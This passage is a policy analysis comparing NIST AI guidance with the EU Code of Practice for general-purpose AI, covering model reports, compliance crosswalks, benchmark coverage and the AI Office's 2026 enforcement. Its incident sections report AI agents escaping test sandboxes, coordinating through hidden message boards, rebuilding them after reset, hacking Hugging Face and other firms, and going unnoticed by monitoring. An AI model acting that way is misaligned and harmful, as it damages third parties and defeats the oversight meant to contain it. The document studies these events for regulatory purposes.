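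A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a similarly safe or safer model. For other models, the Code doesn't specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so the signatory presumably makes the first judgement. It could argue that a public version would add nothing because the AI Office already has the full report, but that argument would be weak for an advanced model, since hospitals, power companies and outside researchers can't prepare for risks they don't know about.

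NIST's guidance calls for more public disclosure than the Code does. NIST AI 800-1 recommends regular public reports with as much detail about tests as a developer can disclose without endangering public safety, and doesn't limit publication to cases where it is necessary, as the Code does. A developer following NIST's guidance might well publish more than a signatory that did the minimum, while telling the regulator much less.

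The Model Report also addresses only part of Martino Lena's complaint about undisclosed judgements. None of the items specifically requires the signatory to explain why it stopped testing when it did. A developer could report 30 runs of the simulated attack without explaining why it didn't do 300 unless the AI Office asked, and outsiders would have no way to ask.

### A system card compared with a Model Report

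Large developers already publish long documents, usually called system cards or model cards, when they release a new model. These cards resemble the transparency reports in NIST AI 800-1, but would likely leave gaps if used as Model Reports. The table illustrates those gaps using a composite card made up of sections that such documents commonly contain. Because cards differ between companies, the table isn't evidence about any one developer.

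| Section of the composite card | Model Report items it partly covers | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its training | Model description (7.1) | Details of the architecture, differences between all versions, and the full specification |
| Safeguards and refusals | Safety mitigations (7.3) | A complete list of mitigations, with the limitations of each |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Evaluation results (7.3) | All relevant results, five random samples from each evaluation, and estimates of probability and severity |
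| Tests for deception and other unwanted behaviour | Evidence on loss of control (7.3) | An account of how the behaviour could lead to serious harm, and an estimate of that risk |
| Outside testing | External reports (7.4) | The evaluators' own reports, the access they had, and the reasons for choosing them |
| The decision to release | Reasons for proceeding (7.2) | The safety margin and the conditions that would undo the justification |
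| None | Security and plans for the next six months (7.3); changes to the risk landscape (7.5) | Everything |

The card covers test results and safeguards best, and a public summary under Measure 10.2 must also cover these. A developer that publishes a thorough card has probably prepared most of the material for that summary. Companies sometimes publish what the card leaves out elsewhere, such as in a separate specification of the model's intended behaviour, and the Code lets them link to these documents.

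Most of the other gaps have sensible explanations. Publishing a detailed description of a company's defences would help thieves, and publishing its plans for the next six months would help competitors. Random samples from a test on biological weapons could themselves be dangerous. A card with little detail therefore doesn't show that the Model Report the developer sent to the AI Office also lacked detail.

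The gaps in what companies disclose about the release decision are harder to excuse. In a typical model card, a company may explain that the model stayed below its threshold, but readers also need to know how far below, how much error the company allowed for, and what would change its decision. A company could publish most of that without helping an attacker.

A signatory could use one document for both purposes by adding a confidential annex to its public card. The Code seems to allow this, since it permits delivery through a public link or a secure channel. The annex would have to be substantial, because it would contain most of the argument as well as the confidential details.

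### Records and a justified case

The main difference is that NIST asks developers to keep records, while the Code requires signatories to use their records to justify a decision to a regulator. NIST AI 800-1 comes closer to the Code by calling for a written basis for deployment, but that document covers only misuse and stays inside the company. A signatory's justification must cover every systemic risk, and the regulator can disagree with it.

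One objection to the Code is that it may improve developers' paperwork without making their models safer. A company's lawyers can write a persuasive justification for almost any decision, and the AI Office has to read hundreds of pages from several developers, perhaps within the same month. If nobody there had time to check a Model Report's samples or question its assumptions, the report would do little more than an internal file would.

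This objection has some merit, but having to commit to a position matters more than it implies. Once a developer has told a regulator which events would undo its case, it can't easily decide later that those events were unimportant. It also risks more than the embarrassment an inaccurate internal file might cause if leaked, because an inaccurate Model Report can become evidence in an investigation. The benefit still depends on the AI Office reading at least some reports closely enough to find mistakes.

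### How far the NIST file would satisfy EU law

A developer that hasn't signed the Code doesn't have to produce documents called a Framework or a Model Report, but it still has documentation duties. According to the introductory note that Zacherl reproduces, Measure 10.1 covers the part of Annex XI to the AI Act that applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Article 53(1)(a), every provider of such a model must keep the documentation listed there up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. The NIST-aligned developer's records of its tests and safeguards would meet much of this requirement. The developer would probably have to add a fuller description of the model's architecture and of how the model fits into larger systems.

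Under Article 91, as Mondaq explains, the Commission, acting through the AI Office, can also require a provider to produce any additional information needed to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, and can fine it for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer with a well-organised NIST file could respond more quickly and accurately than one that had to reconstruct its decisions from old emails.

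But the file wouldn't demonstrate compliance by itself, because it contains test results and not the explanation that the Commission expects from a company that hasn't signed the Code. The developer could write most of that explanation from its existing records in a few weeks, adding the safety margin and the conditions for reconsidering. The main exception is loss of control, for which the developer still lacks the research.

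The NIST-aligned developer therefore falls well short of Commitments 1 and 7 but comes fairly close to Measure 10.1. It could close most of the gap by writing a Framework and a Model Report, under any titles, and sending them to the AI Office before release. It would also have to keep them current, which would probably take a small permanent team at a company that changes its models every few weeks.

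## Studies that map guidance and company practice onto EU duties

Several published mappings could help the NIST-aligned developer write its gap analysis for the AI Office faster. Some compare NIST's framework with EU law, and others compare the Code with AI companies' promises or with what common tests measure. None seems to match NIST's guidance with the final Code measure by measure, so the developer would still have to do much of the comparison itself.

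### The Berkeley profile

The profile for general-purpose models that Barrett and colleagues wrote at the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to what the developer needs. It keeps the AI RMF's functions and numbering and is partly intended to ease compliance with laws such as the AI Act. Version 1.1, apparently still the newest, came out in January 2025, six months before the Code.

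The Berkeley profile's most valuable addition concerns loss of control, which NIST's own documents wouldn't lead a developer to assess. MAP 5.1 in the AI RMF calls for an organisation to document the likelihood and magnitude of each impact it identifies, but doesn't specify which impacts to look for. The profile's entry for MAP 5.1 has developers determine whether a model could cause severe or catastrophic harm, and lists factors to consider, including the ability to manipulate or deceive people and "loss of understanding and control" of an AI system in the real world. Version 1.1 also expanded the material on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of its dangerous capabilities. A developer that worked through the MAP 5.1 entry would have at least started to analyse all four of the Code's named risks.

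Under MAP 1.5, NIST asks only for a documented risk tolerance, whereas Barrett and colleagues ask for thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks. They cite NIST's advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present as an example, and they make setting such thresholds one of their profile's minimum expectations. A developer that followed the profile would therefore have to set a threshold for stopping, but could choose what that threshold was.

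The profile also adds to GOVERN 4.2, in which NIST has teams communicate about impacts "more broadly". Barrett and colleagues name regulators among the possible audiences but recommend such reporting only "as appropriate", which is much weaker than the Code's requirement to deliver a Model Report by the day of release.

The profile is good evidence of what experts think developers should do, but not of how the AI Office interprets Article 55. Barrett and colleagues published a separate document that maps version 1.1 to the AI Act and other rules, and another that applies the guidance retrospectively to existing models. Neither could take account of the final Code. In Tech Policy Press' *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, which discusses an earlier version of the profile, the Berkeley team argued that voluntary adoption is not enough and that governments should make such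 standards mandatory and give regulators enough authority and resources to enforce them.

In February 2026, Berkeley released a separate profile for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. According to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), the profile uses the same four functions and treats socially persuasive behaviour as a measurable risk. That could help a developer address harmful manipulation, for which NIST's guidance provides no measurable limit. But neither profile is a NIST document, so a developer that adopted them couldn't credit the results to NIST's guidance alone.

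### Crosswalks and the rules for high-risk systems

A crosswalk is a table that lines up the provisions of several frameworks by subject. Many exist for the AI RMF, the AI Act and ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, August 2026) sorts all three into eight domains, such as data quality, human oversight and lifecycle monitoring, and lists the matching provisions for each.

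The table barely covers the duties of companies that provide models with systemic risk. For seven of the domains, Dhiman lists specific articles of the AI Act, and all of them except Article 50, on transparency, belong to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that scores loan applicants. For the eighth, which covers suppliers and other third parties, he pairs "GPAI obligations" with the supply chain material in NIST's Generative AI Profile, without listing the individual obligations. He mentions neither Article 55 nor the Code.

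The table is therefore most detailed on duties that largely don't apply yet. As Dhiman explains, the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, but the obligations for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A developer that used his table to set priorities could spend a year preparing for the high-risk rules instead of the obligations already in force.

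Dhiman, a technical programme manager and the sole author, built the taxonomy by analysing the official texts and the literature about them. He illustrates it with a medical system and a credit-scoring system. He acknowledges that he hasn't validated it in field studies, so it is best understood as a proposal for organising compliance work.

### Why a shared heading doesn't show equal duties

Dhiman's warnings about crosswalks may be more useful to the developer than his table. He argues that three differences remain no matter how carefully someone matches the headings.

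A company can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or truthfully claim to follow the AI RMF, and still not meet a statutory duty on the same subject.

The frameworks also apply at different levels. A company-wide policy on training data doesn't show that the data for a particular system is good enough. Developers of general-purpose models have the same problem, because Article 55(1) applies to each model, while much of the AI RMF concerns the organisation.

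Finally, the AI Act assigns duties by category, while NIST recommends assessing actual risks. A bank's credit-scoring system is high-risk under the Act because the Act lists that use, even if the bank measures the remaining risk and finds it small. The developer of a model above the Act's computing threshold would normally have all four duties in Article 55(1), even if its own tests revealed only modest risks. But this difference matters less for general-purpose models than for credit scoring, because Article 55(1) requires the provider of a model classified as posing systemic risk to evaluate it and assess its actual risks, much as NIST recommends.

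Incident reporting shows how a crosswalk can mislead. Under lifecycle monitoring, Dhiman pairs the Act's articles on monitoring and incident reporting for high-risk systems with NIST's Manage function. A developer with an excellent incident log could mark that row as met without reporting to the AI Office. A crosswalk that split the duty in Article 55(1)(c) into its elements (tracking incidents, documenting them, reporting them and doing so promptly) would show half of it as covered. That would still overstate compliance, because failing to report is a breach however good the log is.

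Two matched provisions may require the same thing, one may include the other, or they may only overlap. If a table doesn't specify which, a developer can use it to find related provisions but not to determine whether meeting one satisfies the other. To address this, Dhiman proposes keeping one set of records and linking each item to every provision it supports. The NIST-aligned developer could do this for Article 55(1) in a table with a row for each element of each duty, leaving a cell empty wherever it had no evidence.

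A developer might do better to start from the EU side. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates advanced models, has published a template for the Code's Framework. The template, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), distinguishes text derived from legal sources from METR's own additions, such as example methods. A developer that filled it in from its NIST records would soon notice which sections it couldn't complete. If it started with NIST's list of outcomes instead, it could finish without noticing that anything the Code requires was missing.

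### Company commitments compared with the third draft

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched companies' published documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft. They covered more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most measures, they found relevant quotations from at least five companies.

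This is fairly strong evidence that the drafters didn't invent most of the Code's requirements, and it weakens the claim that the Code requires things no practical business would do. It doesn't refute Meta's complaint that some measures go beyond the AI Act, because companies can follow practices that the law doesn't require.

The study is much weaker evidence about compliance, which Stelling and colleagues say they didn't intend it to indicate. A company could provide a relevant quotation while promising much less than the measure requires. For example, a sentence about inviting outsiders to test a model would be relevant to external evaluation, but wouldn't show that the testers were independent or had enough time. A company might also break a promise, or follow a good practice without publishing it. Five companies are also fewer than half of the sample, which includes more than a dozen.

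Some of the Code's procedural requirements seem to have had less precedent in industry. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, note that industry practice lagged in incident reporting and in formal adequacy assessments, in which a company checks whether its safety framework is good enough. They make the point in passing, and their study did not measure it. If they are right, a developer that followed NIST's guidance and copied its competitors could still lack a procedure for reporting incidents to a regulator.

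The Code has also changed since the draft that Stelling and colleagues used. The chairs invited written feedback on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* until 30 March 2025, and the final text followed in July. The draft had 16 commitments on safety and security, while the final chapter has ten. Much of the difference comes from merging; for instance, the draft's commitments on external assessors and on protection from retaliation became parts of Appendix 3.5 and Measure 8.3. The subjects therefore still overlap heavily, but much of the wording and numbering differs, so a developer would have to check each quotation against the final measure before relying on it.

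No one appears to have repeated the exercise with the final text. Some of the same researchers have moved on to the related problem of how to decide what counts as "state of the art", a standard that the Code sets for several of its main requirements. The memo *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026) was written by a group that includes a member of the Stelling team and two of the Berkeley profile's authors. The Future Society, which wrote the memo with Oxford researchers, explains that neither the AI Act nor the Code settles what makes a practice state of the art, who should decide, or how to resolve competing claims. The memo proposes treating the state of the art as the product of a process involving a broad group of experts.

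On that view, showing that five competitors do the same thing wouldn't prove that a practice is state of the art, since a common practice could still be worse than what researchers know how to do. This would also affect the NIST-aligned developer, because Article 55(1) itself requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art.

### What public benchmarks test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, which lets developers compare models easily. MEASURE 1.1 in the AI RMF calls for an organisation to select ways of measuring its most significant risks, but does not prescribe them. A developer might therefore be tempted to use well-known public benchmarks for much of its Measure work.

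Prandi and colleagues examined how much those benchmarks would reveal about the risks in the Code. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers, selected five benchmarks the companies commonly used, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions, including 115,700 from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each question by which of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities it tested.

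Most questions were about a few familiar problems. The model counted 104,640 that tested for hallucination (confident false output) and 56,249 for discriminatory bias, but only 31 on offensive cyber capabilities, 17 on CBRN and 5 on autonomy. No question tested whether an AI model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the capabilities and propensities under the Code's four named risks. The last column below shows the capability closest to each risk.

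| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the closest capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

The 88.2% share for manipulation is misleading, although Prandi and colleagues take it as a sign that the industry is well equipped to measure misinformation and stereotyping. Nearly all of those questions test for hallucination or bias. A model's accuracy on a history question doesn't show whether it can change the beliefs of a large population. Counting only questions about manipulation, persuasion and deception lowers the share to about 0.3%. The figure for loss of control has a similar weakness, because 813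 of its 844 questions concern misalignment with human values, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

#### How far to trust the counts

The labelling model agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions. Its kappa score was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But the sample was too small to test how well the model applied the rarest labels. If only 17 questions in the whole collection concerned CBRN, the sample had about a 5% chance of containing even one. Some totals also differ between the study's tables, but the difference for hallucination is about 2%, too small to affect the conclusion.

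The choice of benchmarks matters more. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they considered them less relevant to safety. They also left out SecureBio, a biology test their own review found in documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Including it would probably have raised the CBRN count. They acknowledge that companies also use more specialised and often confidential tests. The study therefore shows that these six benchmarks are poor evidence on three of the four risks, and arguably on the fourth, but not that developers never test for those risks.

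A developer that relied on these benchmarks could send the AI Office nearly 200,000 test results that show almost nothing about whether its model could help with a biological attack. The NIST-aligned developer would do better, because the Generative AI Profile and NIST AI 800-1 would lead it to test for dangerous capabilities and use red-teaming. Loss of control is again the exception, and the common benchmarks wouldn't fill that gap.

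#### A newer collection of safety benchmarks

More suitable public tests exist. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) selected 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four named risks, and ran them on 18 models. They scored each model on four reworded versions of each item and one simulated work setting with added pressure to comply, and excluded answers to the original questions, which the model might have seen in training.

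The results depended heavily on how the researchers combined the scores. If a model responds safely to four of the five versions and fails completely on the fifth, its average for that item is 80 out of 100, but its worst score is 0. When Emmerson and colleagues counted only the worst score for each item, the models' results fell by 14 to 37 points. Some of this drop is inevitable, because the lowest of five scores can't be higher than their average. A human reviewer also found that only 83% of the sampled rewrites preserved the original harm, so some versions may have tested something else. Still, an attacker needs only one wording that works, so the worst score is more relevant to misuse than the average.

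Even these tests wouldn't supply the measurable tiers in Commitment 4, because they mainly measure whether a model behaves safely and not what it could do without its safeguards. Emmerson and colleagues let users include capability by combining the safety score *s* with a general capability score *c*:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

The user chooses the weight *w*, between 0 and 1. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 50 gets 80 if capability has no weight, about 63 if *w* is 0.5, and 50 if only capability counts. Comparing these results helps people see how much a grade depends on the weighting. But the capability score *c* comes from an index of general ability, so people can't use it to tell whether the model has reached a particular threshold for biological or cyber risk.

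Emmerson and colleagues state that their dashboard is not a complete measure of systemic risk or legal compliance. In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 said they understood what the score meant, but only 10 said they understood what it did not represent.

### OpenAI's account of its own alignment

Companies also publish accounts of how their practices match the Code. They have a strong interest in appearing compliant, but these accounts can still show how they interpret their duties. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) appeared on 31 July, two days before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules. It cites the company's testing before release, system cards, use of outside experts, and work with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. It doesn't go through the Code's measures one by one or mention that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face earlier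 that month.

The post refers to a more detailed document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. This is the company's public summary of the Framework it keeps under the Code, and it also covers a California law on advanced models. Parts of it follow the Code closely. OpenAI has defined three tiers each for cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule this out, which is a form of safety margin. It also documents the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

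The summary is weaker on two other points. OpenAI has set out no tiers for harmful manipulation, although Measure 4.1 requires them for all four named risks. It describes its approach to this risk as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of some influence operations, which are easier to recognise across thousands of accounts than in a single conversation. OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit" input from outside experts, whereas Appendix 3.5 requires external evaluators unless an exemption applies. Neither point proves a breach, because the version the AI Office receives may contain more than the public summary.

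OpenAI names the AI RMF among the standards that inform its approach, alongside ISO 42001 and METR's early proposal for responsible scaling policies, but doesn't match any of the RMF's subcategories with a measure in the Code. The company had maintained its own Preparedness Framework since 2023 and still wrote a second document to explain how it meets its legal obligations. General alignment with voluntary guidance probably wouldn't explain how other developers meet theirs either.

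OpenAI and the NIST-aligned developer seem to be in a similar position on manipulation, since both would monitor for it after release without defining a measurable capability tier. If the AI Office accepted this from a signatory, it would have difficulty insisting on a tier from a company that hadn't signed. If it objected, the developer would know that it had to define one.

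## The record of enforcement and incidents in 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to compel developers to answer its questions, so it no longer has to rely on accounts like OpenAI's. It has reason to use this power, because AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during several companies' tests that year.

### Powers over developers

The AI Office has three powers over model providers, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as designed to escalate. The office starts by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 and then require corrective measures, according to Mondaq. The law firm WSGR says that in serious cases the office can request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

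The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore owe up to €600 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could owe up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation can each lead to a fine on their own.

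The office can use information from sources other than providers' own reports. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people and launching a whistleblower tool, and that the Commission reserved the right to interview company staff. Businesses that build products on a model can also file a complaint against its provider, which may lead the office to request information.

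NIST can't order a developer to answer questions, hand over a model or change a product, and CAISI tests only what companies agree to show it. If a developer following NIST guidance recorded a score of 30% on a hacking test in its own files when the true score was 60%, NIST would do nothing. Giving the same figure in a reply to the AI Office could lead to a fine, even if the model never harmed anyone.

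### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month of gaining its enforcement powers, although sources differ on the date. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. The office may also have sent the requests on more than one day.

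Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market. The second covered copyright and summaries of training data, and it went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published those summaries or taken part in informal talks with the office. EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* reports that the Commission had questioned more than 30 providers, but most of them may have received only the second set. The Commission hasn't published how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

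The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its requests. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), she said they did not cover every provider because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. A company that received no letter may therefore have answered the same questions informally.

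In October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

The NIST-aligned developer would find that question awkward. NIST AI 800-1 recommends protecting the model from theft, and some of those defences, such as strict controls on what may leave the network, would also help contain the model. But a developer that planned only for human attackers might never test whether its own agents could get past those controls.

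The letters were titled "Simple request for information". For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, a simple request carries no obligation to reply, but Mondaq warns that a model provider that ignores a request risks the full fine. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. In his view, the office now expects a provider either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. This is an account from the providers' side, not an official position, but it supports the view that the Code is the practical standard even for companies that haven't signed it.

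### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident that raised the most questions happened before the AI Office had its new powers. Two OpenAI employees explained it at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Küsters summarised their account in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, written for the European policy think tank CEP.

OpenAI was running many copies of its models as agents in tests that were supposed to be isolated. The agents began using an internal package manager, software that distributes code libraries within a company, as a shared message board. When one agent found a way out of its test environment, it posted the method and others reused it. OpenAI discovered the board, reset it and closed the vulnerabilities that had made it possible. An agent that was still running rebuilt the board within two days. The agents started sharing exploits again and eventually reached Hugging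 Face's systems.

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in that week and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its August technical report, OpenAI says it made the discovery the day before that announcement.

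| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 11 to Monday 13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| Thursday 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems |
| Monday 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| Tuesday 21 | OpenAI announces this publicly |
| Saturday 25 | Five days have passed since OpenAI's finding |

#### Applying the five-day deadline

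If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its initial report under the Code was due on 25 July. The two-day deadline would apply only if the attack had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and no public account suggests that it did.

The count could arguably start earlier. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to Küsters, OpenAI already knew by then that its agents had been sharing ways to escape. A company in that position might reasonably have suspected its own models the same day, which would have made the report due on 21 July. But the announcement named no developer, and OpenAI still had to check its records, so a finding four days later doesn't look slow.

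OpenAI seems to have told the Commission in time on either count. On 31 July a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI presumably did so by 21 July.

But a briefing isn't necessarily a full initial report. Euractiv reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack. On 7 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI but, according to EFE, declined to say when it arrived. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI met the formal deadline.

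#### How OpenAI found out

A reporting deadline does little good if the developer doesn't notice what its models are doing. According to Küsters, OpenAI's monitoring system didn't detect the agents' coordination, which came to light roughly two months later because the models' heavy traffic contributed to an unrelated outage.

Some agents had apparently recognised in their written reasoning that what they were doing was illegitimate. Such a warning sign may be obvious in a single record but nearly useless across millions, because false alarms can far outnumber real ones. In a hypothetical set of 10 million test runs with 10 attempted escapes, a monitor that caught all 10 but wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless runs would also send staff about 10,000 false alarms.

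### Whether OpenAI had to report the attack

Küsters argues that the attack probably fell outside the AI Act's reporting rules because the Act excludes testing before release, which left no clear way to report it to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch take the opposite view.

Much of the disagreement depends on which models took part. Küsters mentions only an unreleased model, but the agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was a released product available in Europe. This makes the case for a duty to report stronger.

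It is much less clear whether the Act would cover an attack that involved only an unreleased model. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, have said that current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. The Commission rejects this. According to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Regnier said that the Commission can enforce the law against any provider "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

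That condition could matter in the Hugging Face case, because the platform is American. An attack on it may still affect the many European companies that download models from it, but the Commission would have to show this. The Commission's reading is also untested in court.

As a signatory, OpenAI had also committed to reporting incidents that happen before release, but the law remains unclear on this point. Küsters recommends that the Commission clarify it through the Code or new guidance, and notes that aviation accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

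American state law might not have required a report either. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define the same way. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face attack qualified.

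### Other incidents and how they came to light

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations during cybersecurity tests. On 18 September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it treated as within the scope of its test.

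Independent researchers revealed two more cases involving OpenAI. Between 11 May and 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German website for software developers, as another message board. According to EFE, the researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site. In September, other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit flaws.

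| Incident | How the public learned of the developer's role | Contact with the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | OpenAI's announcement, after the victim disclosed the attack | Incident reported, date not public |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Anthropic's announcement | Briefed before the announcement |
| Three companies (Google) | Google's announcement | Not known |
| DseWiki (OpenAI) | Independent researchers | Accounts conflict |
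| RubyGems (OpenAI) | Independent researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

EFE and Euractiv differ on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki case. EFE presents the incident report that Regnier confirmed as being about the wiki, while Euractiv reports that OpenAI did not report that case. Regnier's words, as EFE quotes them, don't specify the incident, and he may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. If so, EFE could be right that he confirmed a report, and Euractiv could be right that OpenAI didn't report the DseWiki case.

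Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" rather narrowly. That interpretation is defensible for RubyGems, since a failed attack would be at most a near miss, which doesn't start any deadline under the Code. The DseWiki case is harder to classify, because thousands of unwanted edits are a nuisance for whoever runs the site but don't obviously amount to serious harm to property or a serious cybersecurity breach. The case has a clearer connection to the EU than the Hugging Face attack, because the website is German.

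If a developer reports only the incidents it considers serious, the AI Office has to learn about the rest from the press. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem, since on 16 September it disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed the Code, so their conduct is weak evidence of what a developer outside it, such as Meta, would do after a similar incident. They also had reasons other than the Code to disclose, such as the likelihood that a victim or researcher would identify them anyway.

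### Further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office's contact with the two companies appeared to become more formal in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both after their agents had hacked outside organisations. It said the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent requests for information. Constantin notes that her publication could not independently verify this. Hardwareluxx reported that the legal form of the requests was unknown and that the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a sanction.

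If the report is right, OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary submissions didn't answer the office's questions, even though both companies have large safety teams and publish long documents about their models. The NIST records that a developer keeps might not answer them either.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a report by the news outlet Rapporteur, in which a Commission spokesperson said that the questions concerned:

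- how many incidents had happened
- where the EU was affected
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response
- reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The Commission asked where the EU was affected, possibly to gather evidence for its own condition that a loss of control during testing must affect the internal market. It also asked how many incidents there were, which suggests it wasn't confident it had heard about all of them.

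A developer with a complete NIST incident log could answer the first question quickly, and would have a record of what it changed after each incident. The last question would be harder, because it concerns whether a developer will still be able to supervise its models, and NIST's guidance doesn't address loss of control.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't seem to have announced any model evaluation, finding of a breach or fine against a provider under Article 55. Four months is a short time for a regulator to complete an investigation, and Mondaq describes information requests as a step before formal proceedings.

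### The objection that the duties rest on self-declaration

In November, an open letter asked the European Council, made up of the leaders of the EU's member states, for more forceful action. Three non-profit groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories argue that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results, and the Commission to follow up its information requests with its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

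Their description of the duties is largely accurate. Even the Code's checks depend partly on the developer, which chooses the external evaluators and draws the random samples for its Model Report. The AI Office can test a model itself, though it hasn't publicly used that power.

The Commission calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and, according to The New Indian Express, says they have already forced providers to hand over information. Regnier declined to give details, so outsiders cannot judge how useful that information was. The AI Office had about 125 staff in October. Benifei considers this much too few, and Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, agrees that the office needs far more people and technical expertise.

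Verification also requires access to the models. The Next Web reports that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June to share it. The New Indian Express links the delay to US export control orders, and an EU official told the newspaper that the problem could arise again. The AI Office can now demand access under EU law, but an American developer might then have to choose between complying with that demand and obeying an order from its own government.

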